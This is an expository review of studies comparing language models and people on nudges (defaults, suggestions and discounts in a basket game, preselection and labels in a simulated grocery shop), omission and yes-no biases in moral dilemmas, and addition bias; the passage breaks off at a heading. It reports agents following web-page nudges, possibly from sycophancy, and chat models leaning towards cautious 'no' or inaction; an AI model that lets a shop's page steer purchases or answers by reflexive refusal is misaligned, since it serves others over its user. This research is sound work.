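Researchers could give people Soffer and colleagues' prompts to read alone on a screen, with the same seven answers and no one watching. If people's conformity then fell from about a third to the models' level, the physical presence of the group would explain most of the difference between people and models. If it stayed near a third, people would be more susceptible than models even to a written list of answers.

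## Defaults, suggestions and other nudges

Many nudges provide less information than the conformity experiments, in which a model could read other participants' answers. If a web shop preselects one of two products, more customers buy it, although the preselection adds no argument or endorsement. Language models now encounter such defaults too, because people have begun to use them as agents, which carry out tasks by operating software such as a web browser. An agent that buys groceries sees much the same page as a human customer.

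It is often hard to tell whether following a nudge is a mistake, because a choice between tomatoes, for example, has no known right answer. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, avoided this problem by using a game in which every choice has a known value. They took the game and its human results from Callaway and colleagues (2023), who had used it to predict how nudges affect people.

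### Baskets and hidden prizes

Each round shows a table with a column for each basket and a row for each type of prize. The player sees how many points each type is worth, and these values always add up to 30. Each box hides the number of prizes of one type in one basket, which ranges from 0 to 10 and averages 5. The player opens as many boxes as they like, usually for 2 points each, and then picks a basket. Their score is the value of the prizes in that basket minus the points spent opening boxes.

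The instructions include an example with five baskets and two types of prize, A (23 points each) and B (7 points each):

1. The player opens the A box of basket 2 and finds 4 prizes.
2. They open the B box of basket 3, which holds 3 prizes, and the A box of basket 4, which holds 5.
3. They choose basket 4, which turns out to hold 5 A prizes and 4 B prizes.

$$(5 \times 23) + (4 \times 7) - (3 \times 2) = 137$$

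An average basket is worth 5 × 30 = 150 points, so this player would usually have done better by picking at random. A good player opens only the few boxes that could change the decision. Cherep and colleagues report a score of 183.6 for optimal play.

The researchers turned the grid into a text table and gave it to eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all of which have since been replaced by newer versions. Each model played 300 to 340 rounds of each version of the game with each style of prompt, and the researchers matched these rounds to ones that people had already played. Although the human data were reused, the comparison is closer than most of that kind. People earned a cent for every 30 points, which gave them a small incentive to play well.

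### When accepting the default pays

In the first version, the player was first offered a default basket in half of the rounds, and could accept it at once or decline and play as usual. The default was always the basket with the most prizes in total, and the instructions explained that this basket is worth the most if all prizes have the same value.

The table gives average scores without and with the offer, and how often each player ended up with the default basket when the game offered it.

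| Player | Score without default | Score with default | Chose the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 160.9 | 174.9 | 88% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 146.5 | 179.0 | 99% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 143.0 | 179.5 | 100% (inferred) |
| GPT-4o | 162.7 | 179.5 | 100% |
| o3-Mini | 158.9 | 179.5 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 151.1 | 177.1 | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 159.6 | 175.6 | 89–91% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148.3 | 179.5 | 100% |
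| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 163.0 | 178.3 | 89–91% |

Without the offer, people chose the same basket 51% of the time, so the default moved them by 37 percentage points. Most of the models started from about the same level and moved by up to 49 points. Cherep and colleagues call the models "hypersensitive" because people are already sensitive to nudges and the models appeared even more sensitive.

That word seems harsh given the scores. Four models earned exactly 179.54 points, which is very unlikely unless all four accepted the default in every round and opened no boxes. So a player who always accepts without opening a box earns about 179.5 points, only about four fewer than with optimal play. Declining the default can therefore gain a player little, and opening just two boxes would use up those four points. People accepted less often than the models and earned slightly less, although the difference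 in scores could be due to chance.

The default helped the weakest players most. When GPT-4o Mini played alone, it opened so many boxes that it scored below the 150 points a random pick would earn. The default raised its score by about 37 points, compared with 14 for people. A user who had asked GPT-4o Mini to play for them would have wanted it to take the default every time.

Blindly accepting the default can still be poor judgement, because the default ignores what the prizes are worth. Suppose A prizes are worth 25 points and B prizes 5. The default would be a basket with 3 A and 9 B, which holds twelve prizes worth 120 points, rather than one with 7 A and 3 B, which holds ten prizes worth 190. A careful player who saw such unequal values would be wary of the default.

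Defaults outside the laboratory have the same weakness. *Reason Defaults*, a study of human decisions, points out that an option chosen to suit most people can mislead those with unusual interests. It proposes explaining why the default was selected and who should choose something else. The basket game already gives part of this explanation, but people and most models made little use of it. People accepted the default about as often when it was the best basket as when it was not.

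Unless it had seen examples of human play, Gemini 1.5 Pro, by contrast, declined every offer and then usually chose the default basket anyway. Cherep and colleagues describe this as oversensitivity in the opposite direction. The model may also have been checking the recommendation before acting on it, which is reasonable, though checking wasn't worthwhile in this game.

The difference between 88% and 100% may also exaggerate how much more sensitive a model is than a typical person. Runs of one model vary less than people do, and a few people will always distrust a recommendation or enjoy opening boxes.

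### When following a suggestion costs points

A nudge that carries less information is a better test of gullibility. In another version of the game, some rounds opened with a suggestion such as "Consider basket 6 - it has 8 A prizes!" The game picked this basket at random from six and revealed its fullest box for free. Always taking the suggested basket without looking further would earn 150 points on average, the same as guessing, whereas always accepting the default earned 179.5.

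A player who ignored the suggestion would pick that basket about 17% of the time. People picked it 37% of the time, while the models ranged from 62% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 99% for Claude 3 Haiku. The suggestion had a much stronger effect on all eight models than on people.

Early suggestions also lowered some models' scores. Without suggestions, GPT-4o scored 171.4, about the same as people, who scored 171.0. With early suggestions, people scored 172.1 and no model scored more than 158.9, so GPT-4o's score fell by at least 12 points. These rounds should have been slightly easier because they offered a sixth basket, which makes the drop stronger evidence that the suggestions hurt GPT-4o's performance.

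Taking a suggestion is sometimes the right choice. In the example above, A prizes are worth 19 points and B prizes 11, so a basket with 8 A prizes is worth about (8 × 19) + (5 × 11) = 207 points, far above the average of 150. But if a game has five types of prize and the suggested basket has 7 of a type worth one point, knowing this is worth only 2 points. Human scores show that people lost nothing in these rounds, but GPT-4o did.

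Other rounds made the suggestion late. After the player had chosen from five baskets, a sixth appeared with its fullest box open, and the player could switch. People took the new basket 34% of the time, about as often as they took early suggestions. The models were much less consistent:

- Five models switched significantly more often than people.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched 43% of the time, which was not clearly different from people.
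- Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-Mini switched only 13% and 15% of the time, significantly less than people.

Gemini 1.5 Flash took the suggestion 62% of the time when it came before the model's choice, but only 13% of the time when it came after. Timing hardly affected people. The model may have stuck to its choice because that choice was already in its context window, much as models in Jordan's experiment stayed consistent with an earlier refusal. It took late suggestions less than half as often as people did, so "hypersensitive" is the wrong word for it.

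The third nudge, highlighting, reduced the price of opening boxes for one randomly chosen prize from 3 points to 1. This stretches the usual definition of a nudge, because it changes a price. The discount gives no information about which basket is best, so a player should take it only if the prize is valuable enough to justify opening the boxes. If a prize is worth one point, opening all five of its boxes costs 5 points and usually improves the choice of basket by about 2 points.

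Cherep and colleagues measured how often the first box a player opened belonged to the discounted prize. The discount raised this rate from 58% to 81% for people. With the discount, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 98%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 93% and o3-Mini 88%. The other five models were below the human rate. The 58% without a discount is surprisingly high for one prize out of three, so these figures are more useful for comparing players than as absolute rates.

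Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 66% to 93%. This 27-point rise is close to the human rise of 23 points, but its odds ratio is more than twice as large (6.8 compared with 3.1).

On these averages, most of the models look less sensitive to highlighting than people. Cherep and colleagues still call all eight hypersensitive, because people held back more than any model when the discounted prize was worth little. That is a better argument than the overall rates, since it concerns whether the player can tell a useful discount from a useless one. But it is evidence that the models judge discounts poorly, which a model can do without responding strongly to the nudge overall.

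The models could use well-chosen information. In a final version of the game, six boxes started open. In some rounds the game chose all six at random, and in others it chose three using a formula that Callaway and colleagues had designed to help human players. The formula raised people's average score from 162.7 to 174.5. With the same open boxes, o3-Mini scored 180.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 176.5, neither significantly different from people's average, but several of the other models scored far lower.

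### Step-by-step reasoning and examples of human play

Cherep and colleagues tried two ways of making the models play more like people. One prompt asked the model to reason step by step before acting. Another included 12 example rounds played by people who were not part of the comparison. The researchers did not use these examples with GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose context window was too small, or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

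They compared how many boxes people and models opened before choosing, using a statistic called D, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. A D of 0 means that people and the model opened boxes in the same pattern, and 1 means that the patterns did not overlap at all. In the default version of the game, the three GPT models already differed greatly from people in rounds without the offer, with D between 0.71 and 0.76. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always chose without opening any boxes, whereas GPT-4o Mini often opened them in multiples of five, as if working through whole rows or columns.

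Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference to most models. The examples helped more, lowering D to between 0.16 and 0.34 for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o3-Mini. In the suggestion game, GPT-4o's box-opening became statistically indistinguishable from people's (D = 0.12).

Neither prompt removed the models' sensitivity to nudges. The examples for the default game were split evenly between rounds in which people accepted the offer and rounds in which they declined it, so a model that copied them would have accepted about half the time. The models learned to search for information more as people do, but their responses to nudges did not become humanlike.

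### Six newer models in an online grocery shop

A game with point values is some way from what agents do for their users. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested newer models in a simulated online grocery shop. They modelled it on a human experiment by Ingendahl, Hummel and colleagues (2021), in *Who can be nudged?*

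Each agent shopped for a user who was planning a meal for friends and still needed tomatoes, bananas, bread, coffee beans, milk and pasta. The shop offered two products of each kind, each with a picture and a short description. The agent used a real browser to choose one product from each pair, review the basket and confirm the order. One group of agents saw a neutral shop. For a second group, the shop had preselected one product in each pair. For a third, it labelled one product as having the highest customer satisfaction rate in its category.

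Halimeh and colleagues nudged half of the agents towards one set of products and half towards the other. Any preference for a particular product, such as a loaf of bread, therefore cancels out, and agents who ignore a nudge should choose the nudged product 50% of the time. They ran 3,600 agents on six models, with reasoning off for half of the agents and set to high for the rest. Each combination of model, nudge and reasoning setting had 100 agents, who together made 600 choices.

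The table gives the estimated share of choices that went to the nudged product. The Gemini figures for the satisfaction label are the study's regression coefficients converted into percentages.

| Model | Default, no reasoning | Default, high reasoning | Label, no reasoning | Label, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 73% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89% | 88% | 91% | 99% |
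| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 48% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% | 88% | 83% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 99% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| All six | 92% | 86% | 96% | 98% |

Both nudges worked on every model. Averaged over the two reasoning settings, the default multiplied the odds of choosing the nudged product by 8.7, and the label multiplied them by 37. Odds ratios become very large when a model chooses a product nearly 100% of the time, so the percentages are a better guide here. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 chose the labelled product almost every time, which produced an odds ratio of 354.

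Cherep and colleagues suspect that models follow nudges partly out of sycophancy, a habit of pleasing the user that they pick up from human feedback. In the basket game, the suggestion came from the same source as the instructions, so a model could have taken it for a request. In the grocery shop, the user made the request and the web page supplied the nudge, and the agents still followed it. Obedience to the user therefore can't be the whole explanation. (The user did ask the agents to follow the website's instructions carefully, which may have made them more trusting of the page.)

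### More reasoning, weaker defaults

Halimeh and colleagues expected reasoning to weaken the effect of defaults and strengthen the effect of satisfaction labels. They drew on dual-process theory, which divides human thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, deliberate kind. On their account, a default works automatically because keeping the preselected product takes no thought, while a satisfaction label works only on someone who reads it and considers it.

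The pooled results match this prediction. High reasoning cut the odds of keeping the default roughly in half (odds ratio 0.51) and raised the odds of choosing the labelled product by 71%. The share of labelled products that agents chose rose only from 96% to 98%, though Halimeh and colleagues describe this as an increase in susceptibility of about 70%.

These averages combine large changes in a few models with very small changes in others. The default effect clearly weakened in three of the six. In Gemini 3.5 Flash it disappeared, falling from 84% to 48%, and in GPT-5.4 it fell by 11 points. Both Claude models kept the default about as often with reasoning as without.

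Reasoning clearly increased the label's effect only in GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The effect decreased slightly in GPT-5.4 and could not increase in Claude Sonnet 4.6, which already chose the labelled product every time. The evidence that reasoning weakens defaults is therefore stronger than the evidence that it strengthens social influence. Halimeh and colleagues also found that defaults influenced smaller models more strongly and the label influenced larger ones more strongly, but they had not predicted this and treat it as tentative.

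The two nudges also differ in how much information they carry, which can explain the pattern without dual-process theory. According to the label, other customers were happier with one product. That is a sensible reason to choose it when two cartons of milk are otherwise about equally good, and an agent that reasons for longer is more likely to notice this. A preselected box gives no obvious reason to keep it, so an agent that looks for reasons has less cause to leave it selected.

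It is hard to call either choice an error, because Ingendahl and colleagues had pretested the products to make sure that consumers liked both in each pair about equally. An agent that knows nothing about its user's tastes loses nothing by keeping the preselected pasta. The risk is that a shop could preselect the product with the highest profit margin, and most of these agents would buy it. Tests with equally liked products can't show whether the agents would still do so if the product were plainly worse for the user.

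### The human shoppers

Ingendahl and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,561 people. In the first, they asked 519 people from a German online panel to imagine that they had invited friends to dinner. Participants saw a default, a label identifying the product with the highest customer recommendation rate, or both on the same product. The experiment had no neutral shop, because the same balancing of products sets the expected rate of choosing the target product without a nudge at 50%.

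Both nudges influenced people's choices, and Halimeh and colleagues report that the agents responded more strongly than these participants. To decide how many people to recruit, Ingendahl and colleagues used a value from earlier studies with the same kind of task, which corresponds to people choosing the nudged product about 59% of the time. This figure is far below the agents' average of 86% to 98%, but the comparison is rough because 59% was a planning assumption, not a result of the experiment.

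The effects were therefore amplified, except that Gemini 3.5 Flash showed no default effect under high reasoning. Part of the amplification may have little to do with susceptibility. A person who dislikes one kind of bread will choose the other whatever the shop preselects, and such preferences weaken any nudge. The agents had only a picture and a short description of each product, and their user had given them no preferences. It would be fairer to tell each agent what its user likes, or to have people run the same errand for a stranger whose tastes they do not know.

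People and agents may also differ in which of the two nudges affects them more. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* reports that reviews of human research have found larger effects for defaults than for any other type of nudge. Among the agents, the label had a stronger effect overall, although the default was stronger for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and, by a small margin, for Claude Haiku 4.5. The human reviews cover many settings besides grocery shops, so this contrast is only suggestive.

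People have no reasoning setting, but they differ in how much they enjoy thinking hard, which psychologists call need for cognition. Ingendahl and colleagues expected people with more of it to resist both nudges, especially defaults, because both offer a shortcut to anyone who would rather not compare products. For social influence, Halimeh and colleagues predicted the opposite for agents. Dual-process theory can treat the same label as either a shortcut or material for careful thought, so it does not by itself settle whether more thinking should strengthen or weaken the label's effect.

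In the human experiments, need for cognition (how much people like thinking) made only a weak and inconsistent difference. People who scored lower were slightly more susceptible to the default, the same direction as in the agents. Halimeh and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Van Gestel and colleagues, in which people were about equally easy to nudge whether they were thinking automatically or deliberately. Turning on reasoning had a larger effect on some of the agents, but that is an experimental treatment, whereas need for cognition is a stable trait that comes with other differences between people.

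Researchers could test whether reasoning weakens all defaults or only uninformative ones by telling some agents that the shop preselected products at random, and others that it preselected what the user bought last time. If defaults work by bypassing thought, high reasoning should weaken both. If agents treat defaults as information, high reasoning should weaken only the random one and might even strengthen the other. The basket game weakly supports the second explanation, because o3-Mini, which reasons before it answers, accepted the useful default every time but took the late suggestion only 15% of the time.

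## Question wording in moral dilemmas

A preselected product sells better partly because keeping it takes no action. People also tend to favor inaction in moral judgments, where they see harm caused by an action as worse than equal harm caused by a failure to act. Psychologists call this omission bias. For example, many people would blame a doctor more for giving a patient a fatal drug than for withholding a lifesaving one.

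People can exploit omission bias through the way they word a question, because the wording often determines which option counts as doing nothing. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who may need surgery. An adviser with this bias might let the operation go ahead if a hospital has already scheduled it, but advise against scheduling the same operation from scratch. Someone who wants the surgery would therefore do better to book it first and then ask whether to cancel.

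### People and four models on the same dilemmas

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested whether models share this bias. Study 1 gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 people in the United States and to four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Some prompts asked the model for advice, and others asked it to answer as a person would. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the main results held across prompting methods. This makes it less likely that the models were only portraying biased people, a problem in the framing experiment with GPT-3.

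Thirteen of the dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, set the greater good against a moral rule. The models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more than people did. Acting typically breaks the rule in such dilemmas, so a preference for inaction could simply be respect for rules. Cheung and colleagues therefore included versions in which doing nothing served the greater good. According to Dolan, the models preferred inaction whether or not acting would break a rule.

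The other nine dilemmas, such as whether to save water in a drought, were collective action problems, which set self-interest against the good of a group. According to *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, a 404 Media news report with interviews, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required none.

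Cheung and colleagues also conclude that the models were more altruistic than people, which these figures support. A model that was no more altruistic than people and strongly preferred inaction would have chosen the altruistic option much less than half the time when that option required action. The simplest explanation is that the models lean towards both altruism and inaction by about 25 points each. These tendencies cancel out when altruism requires action and add up when it doesn't.

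### One dilemma in four wordings

If every question has the form "Do you do this?", "no" always means inaction, and a preference for inaction looks the same as a preference for the word "no". In Study 2, a preregistered study with 474 human participants, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" sometimes meant acting and sometimes meant not acting. The omission bias appeared again. Most of the models also leaned towards "no" whatever it meant, so rewording a question could reverse their advice, while people's answers stayed fairly stable.

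404 Media illustrates this with a roommate who needs help while you are on an important call. In a second version, the meeting has not started and you are already with her, so carrying on as before now means helping. Each situation allows two questions, which makes four wordings. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model would help half the time if it had no bias, that omission bias shifts its choices 10 points towards carrying on as before, and that a separate bias shifts them 15 points towards "no".

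| Situation | Question | Answer that means helping | Shift from omission bias | Shift from "no" bias | Share that helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the call | Do you leave to help her? | Yes | −10 | −15 | 25% |
| On the call | Do you stay in the meeting? | No | −10 | +15 | 55% |
| Already with her | Do you go to the meeting? | No | +10 | +15 | 75% |
| Already with her | Do you stay with her? | Yes | +10 | −15 | 45% |

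In the first and third wordings, "no" means carrying on as before, so the biases add up and the model carries on 75% of the time. In the other two, "no" means changing course, so the biases oppose each other and the model carries on only 45% of the time. In each situation, rewording the question changes which option the model chooses more often, although the facts are the same. A person with the same omission bias but no preference for "no" would help 40% of the time when on the call and 60% of the time when already with her, however the question was worded.

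An experimenter who used only the first and third wordings would overestimate the omission bias at 25 points. Averaging all four recovers the true values, because each answer then means carrying on in half of the questions. (Staying to help a roommate is not really an omission, since it takes effort. In this example, "inaction" means keeping to the present course, which psychologists usually study as status quo bias.)

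In Study 3, also preregistered, Cheung and colleagues gave 491 people and the same models everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. 404 Media reports a yes–no difference of 4.6 points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the four models. GPT-4o was the exception to the preference for "no", according to the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*. Cheung and colleagues say researchers have not found this yes–no bias in people, so it is better seen as largely specific to models than as an exaggerated human bias.

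Answering "no" twice can be consistent. As 404 Media describes the Reddit questions, one asked whether the writer was wrong to do something, and the other whether the writer would be wrong not to do it. Someone who finds both choices acceptable should say "no" to both. But people in the study could have reasoned this way too, and their answers differed by only 4.6 points, so this explanation works only if the models treat both choices as acceptable far more often than people do. It does not work for "Do you leave?" and "Do you stay?", because you have to do one or the other.

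### Before and after training for chat

The Wharton studies tested only finished assistants. In Study 4, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one that was only pretrained, one that was also post-trained for chat, and Centaur, which was further trained on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chat version showed strong omission and yes–no biases, while the other two did not.

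The pretrained version had learned from a great deal of human writing but did not show omission bias, which counts against the idea that models pick up the bias by imitating that writing. Centaur's result also suggests that only a particular kind of further training produces the biases. If so, the chat model's preference for inaction resembles the human one but has a different origin.

Human ratings could produce such biases without anyone noticing. An annotator who sees one reply at a time may reasonably prefer a cautious "no", and the inconsistency appears only when someone compares replies to two wordings of the same dilemma. Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that ratings of how good or bad a reply seems are not enough to detect these biases.

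Study 4 covers one family of models, and Cheung and colleagues say only that post-training is the likely source. A pretrained model has little practice at answering questions, so its answers may be close to random, which would make a real bias hard to see. Centaur is the more informative comparison in this respect because it was further trained to respond to experiments.

### The word "no" and its place on the page

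Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' moral answers can change when only the option labels change, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgements do not hold up. Their paper came out two months before the one by Cheung and colleagues, but the criticism matters for both of that paper's findings.

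Option order is a more serious problem for measuring the yes–no bias than for measuring omission bias. "Yes" usually comes first in an instruction such as "Answer yes or no", so a model that tends to choose the last option would seem to favour "no". Omission bias is less affected because averaging over all the wordings cancels out a preference for a word or a position.

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated the effect of the words "yes" and "no" from the effect of the order in which they were offered. Huang gave ten newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 20 dilemmas, 19 of which used stories unchanged from Cheung and colleagues' materials. For each dilemma, Huang asked the model whether it approved of a course of action and, in a separate conversation, whether it opposed it. Half of the prompts offered "yes" first, and the rest offered "no" first.

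With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 endorsed the same course of action 91 percentage points less often when endorsing it meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". The word itself accounted for 70 of those points and its position for 21. This estimate is rough because Sonnet's replies were usable for fewer than half of the planned comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 74 points in the same direction. When the models reasoned first, the gap shrank by 70 points for Sonnet and 31 for Haiku.

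Other models behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini had a gap of only 1 point without reasoning, but leaned towards "yes" by 19 points at low reasoning effort. GPT-5.6 Luna looked nearly unbiased when it answered in words, with a gap of 8 points. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with "A" and "B", alternating which letter meant "yes", Luna preferred the affirmative answer by 42 points on the same scale. That preference fell to between 7 and 13 points, too small to distinguish from zero, when Huang reworded the whole question in the style of Cheung and colleagues instead of only swapping "approve" for "oppose".

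Current models therefore did not show a general preference for "no" in this test. Some have a much larger yes–no bias than the 2024 models did, others have almost none, and a few are biased toward "yes". Huang did not test people on these questions, but the gaps in the two older Claude models are so much larger than the 4.6-point gap in Cheung and colleagues' human data that the change in questions probably does not explain all of the difference.

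The preference for negative answers, where it exists, also appears outside moral dilemmas. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to judge value statements and the sentiment of texts. The models gave more negative judgements when they had to choose between two answers than when they could use a continuous scale.

Indecision probably doesn't explain why models say "no" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" When Huang also asked them to state in their own words what they would do, they committed to a course of action in 97.5% of replies. Two other models classified the replies, and whenever both judged that a reply had chosen a course, they agreed on which one. The choices also agreed well with the tested models' ratings of how acceptable each course was. Someone who wants advice from a chatbot is therefore safer asking "What should I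 do?" than asking for a yes or a no.

### The injured deer and the OMIT benchmark

Lee and colleagues built a larger test of omission bias, called OMIT, because they saw five limits in the work of Cheung and colleagues:

- The dilemmas covered only one moral conflict, between good consequences and moral rules.
- There were only 13 pairs of them.
- They came from earlier research on people, without a repeatable procedure for choosing dilemmas likely to reveal the bias.
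- The models came from only a few families.
- Nobody had tested ways to reduce the bias.

The first two points overlook the collective action problems and the Reddit dilemmas, but 13 pairs is indeed a small basis for ranking models.

In one OMIT dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill the deer humanely waits for instructions, and the question is whether to have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to stop them. A "no" leaves the deer alive in the first version and lets it die in the second. Lee and colleagues count two "no" answers as omission bias and two "yes" answers as action bias. A model that answers "yes" to one and "no" to the other has chosen the same outcome both times.

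The researchers began with 680 ambiguous dilemmas from an existing collection and used a language model to write both versions. They then had a model answer as a supporter of each of five ethical theories, and kept the 218 dilemmas on which the answers for at least two theories consistently favored opposite outcomes. The models being tested were not given these roles.

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
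|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

A model that picked each answer by coin toss would answer "no" to both versions 25% of the time and "yes" to both 25% of the time. The difference between the two columns is therefore better evidence of a bias than the first column alone. Seven of the models lean towards "no" and inaction, some very strongly, and Gemini 2.0 Flash leans the other way. In each of the three model families with two sizes, the larger model answered "no" to both versions less often.

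The selection of dilemmas inflates these rates. The eight models said "no" to both versions in about 30% of the selected dilemmas, compared with 17% in a random sample of all usable ones. This selection suits a benchmark, which has to reveal differences between models, but the rates do not measure how often the bias would affect ordinary requests.

A more basic problem is that "no" means inaction in both versions of every dilemma. OMIT uses only the equivalents of the first and third wordings in the roommate example, so a model that strongly prefers "no" would get a high score even if it had no omission bias. Study 2 had already shown that models can have both biases. Lee and colleagues could separate them by adding questions such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", where "yes" means doing nothing.

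OMIT also has no human group, so it cannot show whether models still have a stronger omission bias than people. The evidence that they did comes from the four models that Cheung and colleagues tested, all from 2024. Lee and colleagues tested five additional frontier models, which also answered "no" to both versions more often in the selected dilemmas than in random ones, so the behaviour has not disappeared.

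One dilemma in Huang's data, about an endowment, gives limited evidence about omission bias that does not depend on "yes" or "no". It has two versions. In one, the option with the better consequences happens by default, and in the other, the main character must sign for it. Models rated this option against its alternative on a scale from −1 to +1. Claude Opus 5 with reasoning off gave it +0.43 when it was the default and −0.46 when it needed a signature, which looks like a strong omission bias. GPT-5.5 rated it almost the same in both versions (−0.24 and −0.27), and GPT-5.4 mini rated it higher when it needed a signature (+0.33 and +0.60). A single dilemma can't establish a model's general tendency, but these three models clearly do not share the same one.

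Lee and colleagues also tried four prompts for reducing the bias. Two of them lowered the average rate of double "no" answers. One asked the model to reason step by step before answering, and the other asked it to state the relevant moral principle first. Both also produced more double "yes" answers, so part of the improvement was a move from one bias to the other.

The other two prompts made the bias worse. One had the model give a tentative answer, argue against it and then answer again. The other had it imagine the reversed version of the dilemma. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that starts with a cautious "no" then justifies it. This would fit Jordan's finding that refusing one request can make a model less willing to grant a smaller one.

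## Human experiments whose effects are absent or reversed in models

When people change something, they tend to add to it rather than take something away, even when taking away would be simpler. Psychologists call this addition bias. Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, gave people and two OpenAI models tasks that they could solve either way, and varied two conditions that might strengthen or weaken the bias. In some cases the models' bias changed in the same direction as people's, but in others it did not change or changed in the opposite direction.

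### Adding and removing

Each participant did one of two tasks. In the grid task, they saw a 4-by-4 pattern of filled and empty boxes, shown as text, and described how to make it symmetrical in both directions by switching as few boxes as possible. In the summary task, they revised a short summary of a newspaper article. An answer counted as additive if the result had more filled boxes, or more words, than the original.

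The first condition was whether removing was more efficient than adding. Some grids needed the same number of switches whether participants filled or emptied boxes, and others needed fewer if participants emptied them. For the summary, the researchers banned a range of lengths. When adding and removing were equally efficient, the range extended 12 words either side of the original length. When removing was more efficient, participants could get out of the range by cutting 6 words or adding 18.

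The second condition was the wording of the instructions, which asked participants either to "change" (or "edit") the material or to "improve" it. In ordinary English, verbs of improvement are associated with adding more often than neutral verbs of change are, so Uhler's team expected "improve" to produce more additive answers.

The first study compared 588 people with 680 runs of GPT-4, and the second compared 751 people with 1,080 runs of GPT-4o. In the first, 57% of people's answers and 71% of GPT-4's were additive. In the second, 54% of people's answers and 96% of GPT-4o's were additive, so both models favored addition more than people did. The table shows how each condition changed the share of additive answers, and asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

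| Condition | Task | People | Model | Model's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing becomes more efficient | Grid, study 1 | 66% → 29%* | GPT-4: 54% → 69%* | Reversed |
| | Summary, study 1 | 57% → 39%* | GPT-4: 78% → 91%* | Reversed |
| | Grid, study 2 | 69% → 40%* | GPT-4o: 96% → 96% | Absent |
| | Summary, study 2 | 63% → 50%* | GPT-4o: 99% → 94%* | Same direction |
| "Improve" replaces the neutral verb | Grid, study 1 | 63% → 61% | GPT-4: 46% → 55% | None in either |
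| | Summary, study 1 | 65% → 73% | GPT-4: 76% → 96%* | Only in the model |
| | Grid, study 2 | 52% → 52% | GPT-4o: 94% → 97% | None in either |
| | Summary, study 2 | 48% → 63%* | GPT-4o: 93% → 99.6%* | Same direction |

The reversals in GPT-4 are hard to interpret because the model could barely do the tasks. It described a symmetrical grid in about 2% of runs, and a model that cannot find either route cannot tell which is shorter. In the summary experiment on efficiency, more than 80% of its revisions fell inside the banned range. Uhler and colleagues suspect that the model had trouble with the "not" in "must not". If so, GPT-4 may have treated the banned range as a target. That alone would produce the reversal, because most of the range lay above the original length in the condition where removing was more efficient.

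GPT-4o's missing effect on the grid is better evidence. It usually answered both in words and with a drawn grid, and 61% to 73% of the drawn grids were correct. Among correct answers, its additive share was still about 95% in both conditions, while people's fell from 69% to 29%. GPT-4o's high share left room for an effect because the predicted change was downwards. If its odds of adding had fallen by the same factor as people's, its share would have dropped from 96% to about 87%, and 270 runs per condition would have been enough to detect that.

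In the summary task, GPT-4o, like people, added less often when adding was less efficient. Its additive share fell by 5 percentage points, compared with 13 for people. Measured in odds, though, its effect was larger, because the odds of adding fell by a factor of 5.6 for GPT-4o and 1.7 for people. GPT-4o's whole drop came from runs with the neutral verb. With "improve", it added almost every time, however inefficient that was. More than nine in ten of its summaries broke the length rule, so this humanlike pattern comes almost entirely from failed answers.

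The human data have a weakness too. In the second study's grid experiment, the researchers could use answers from only 309 of 772 people, partly because many found it difficult to describe a pattern in words. These 309 were therefore probably better at such tasks than the average recruit.

### When every run gives the same answer

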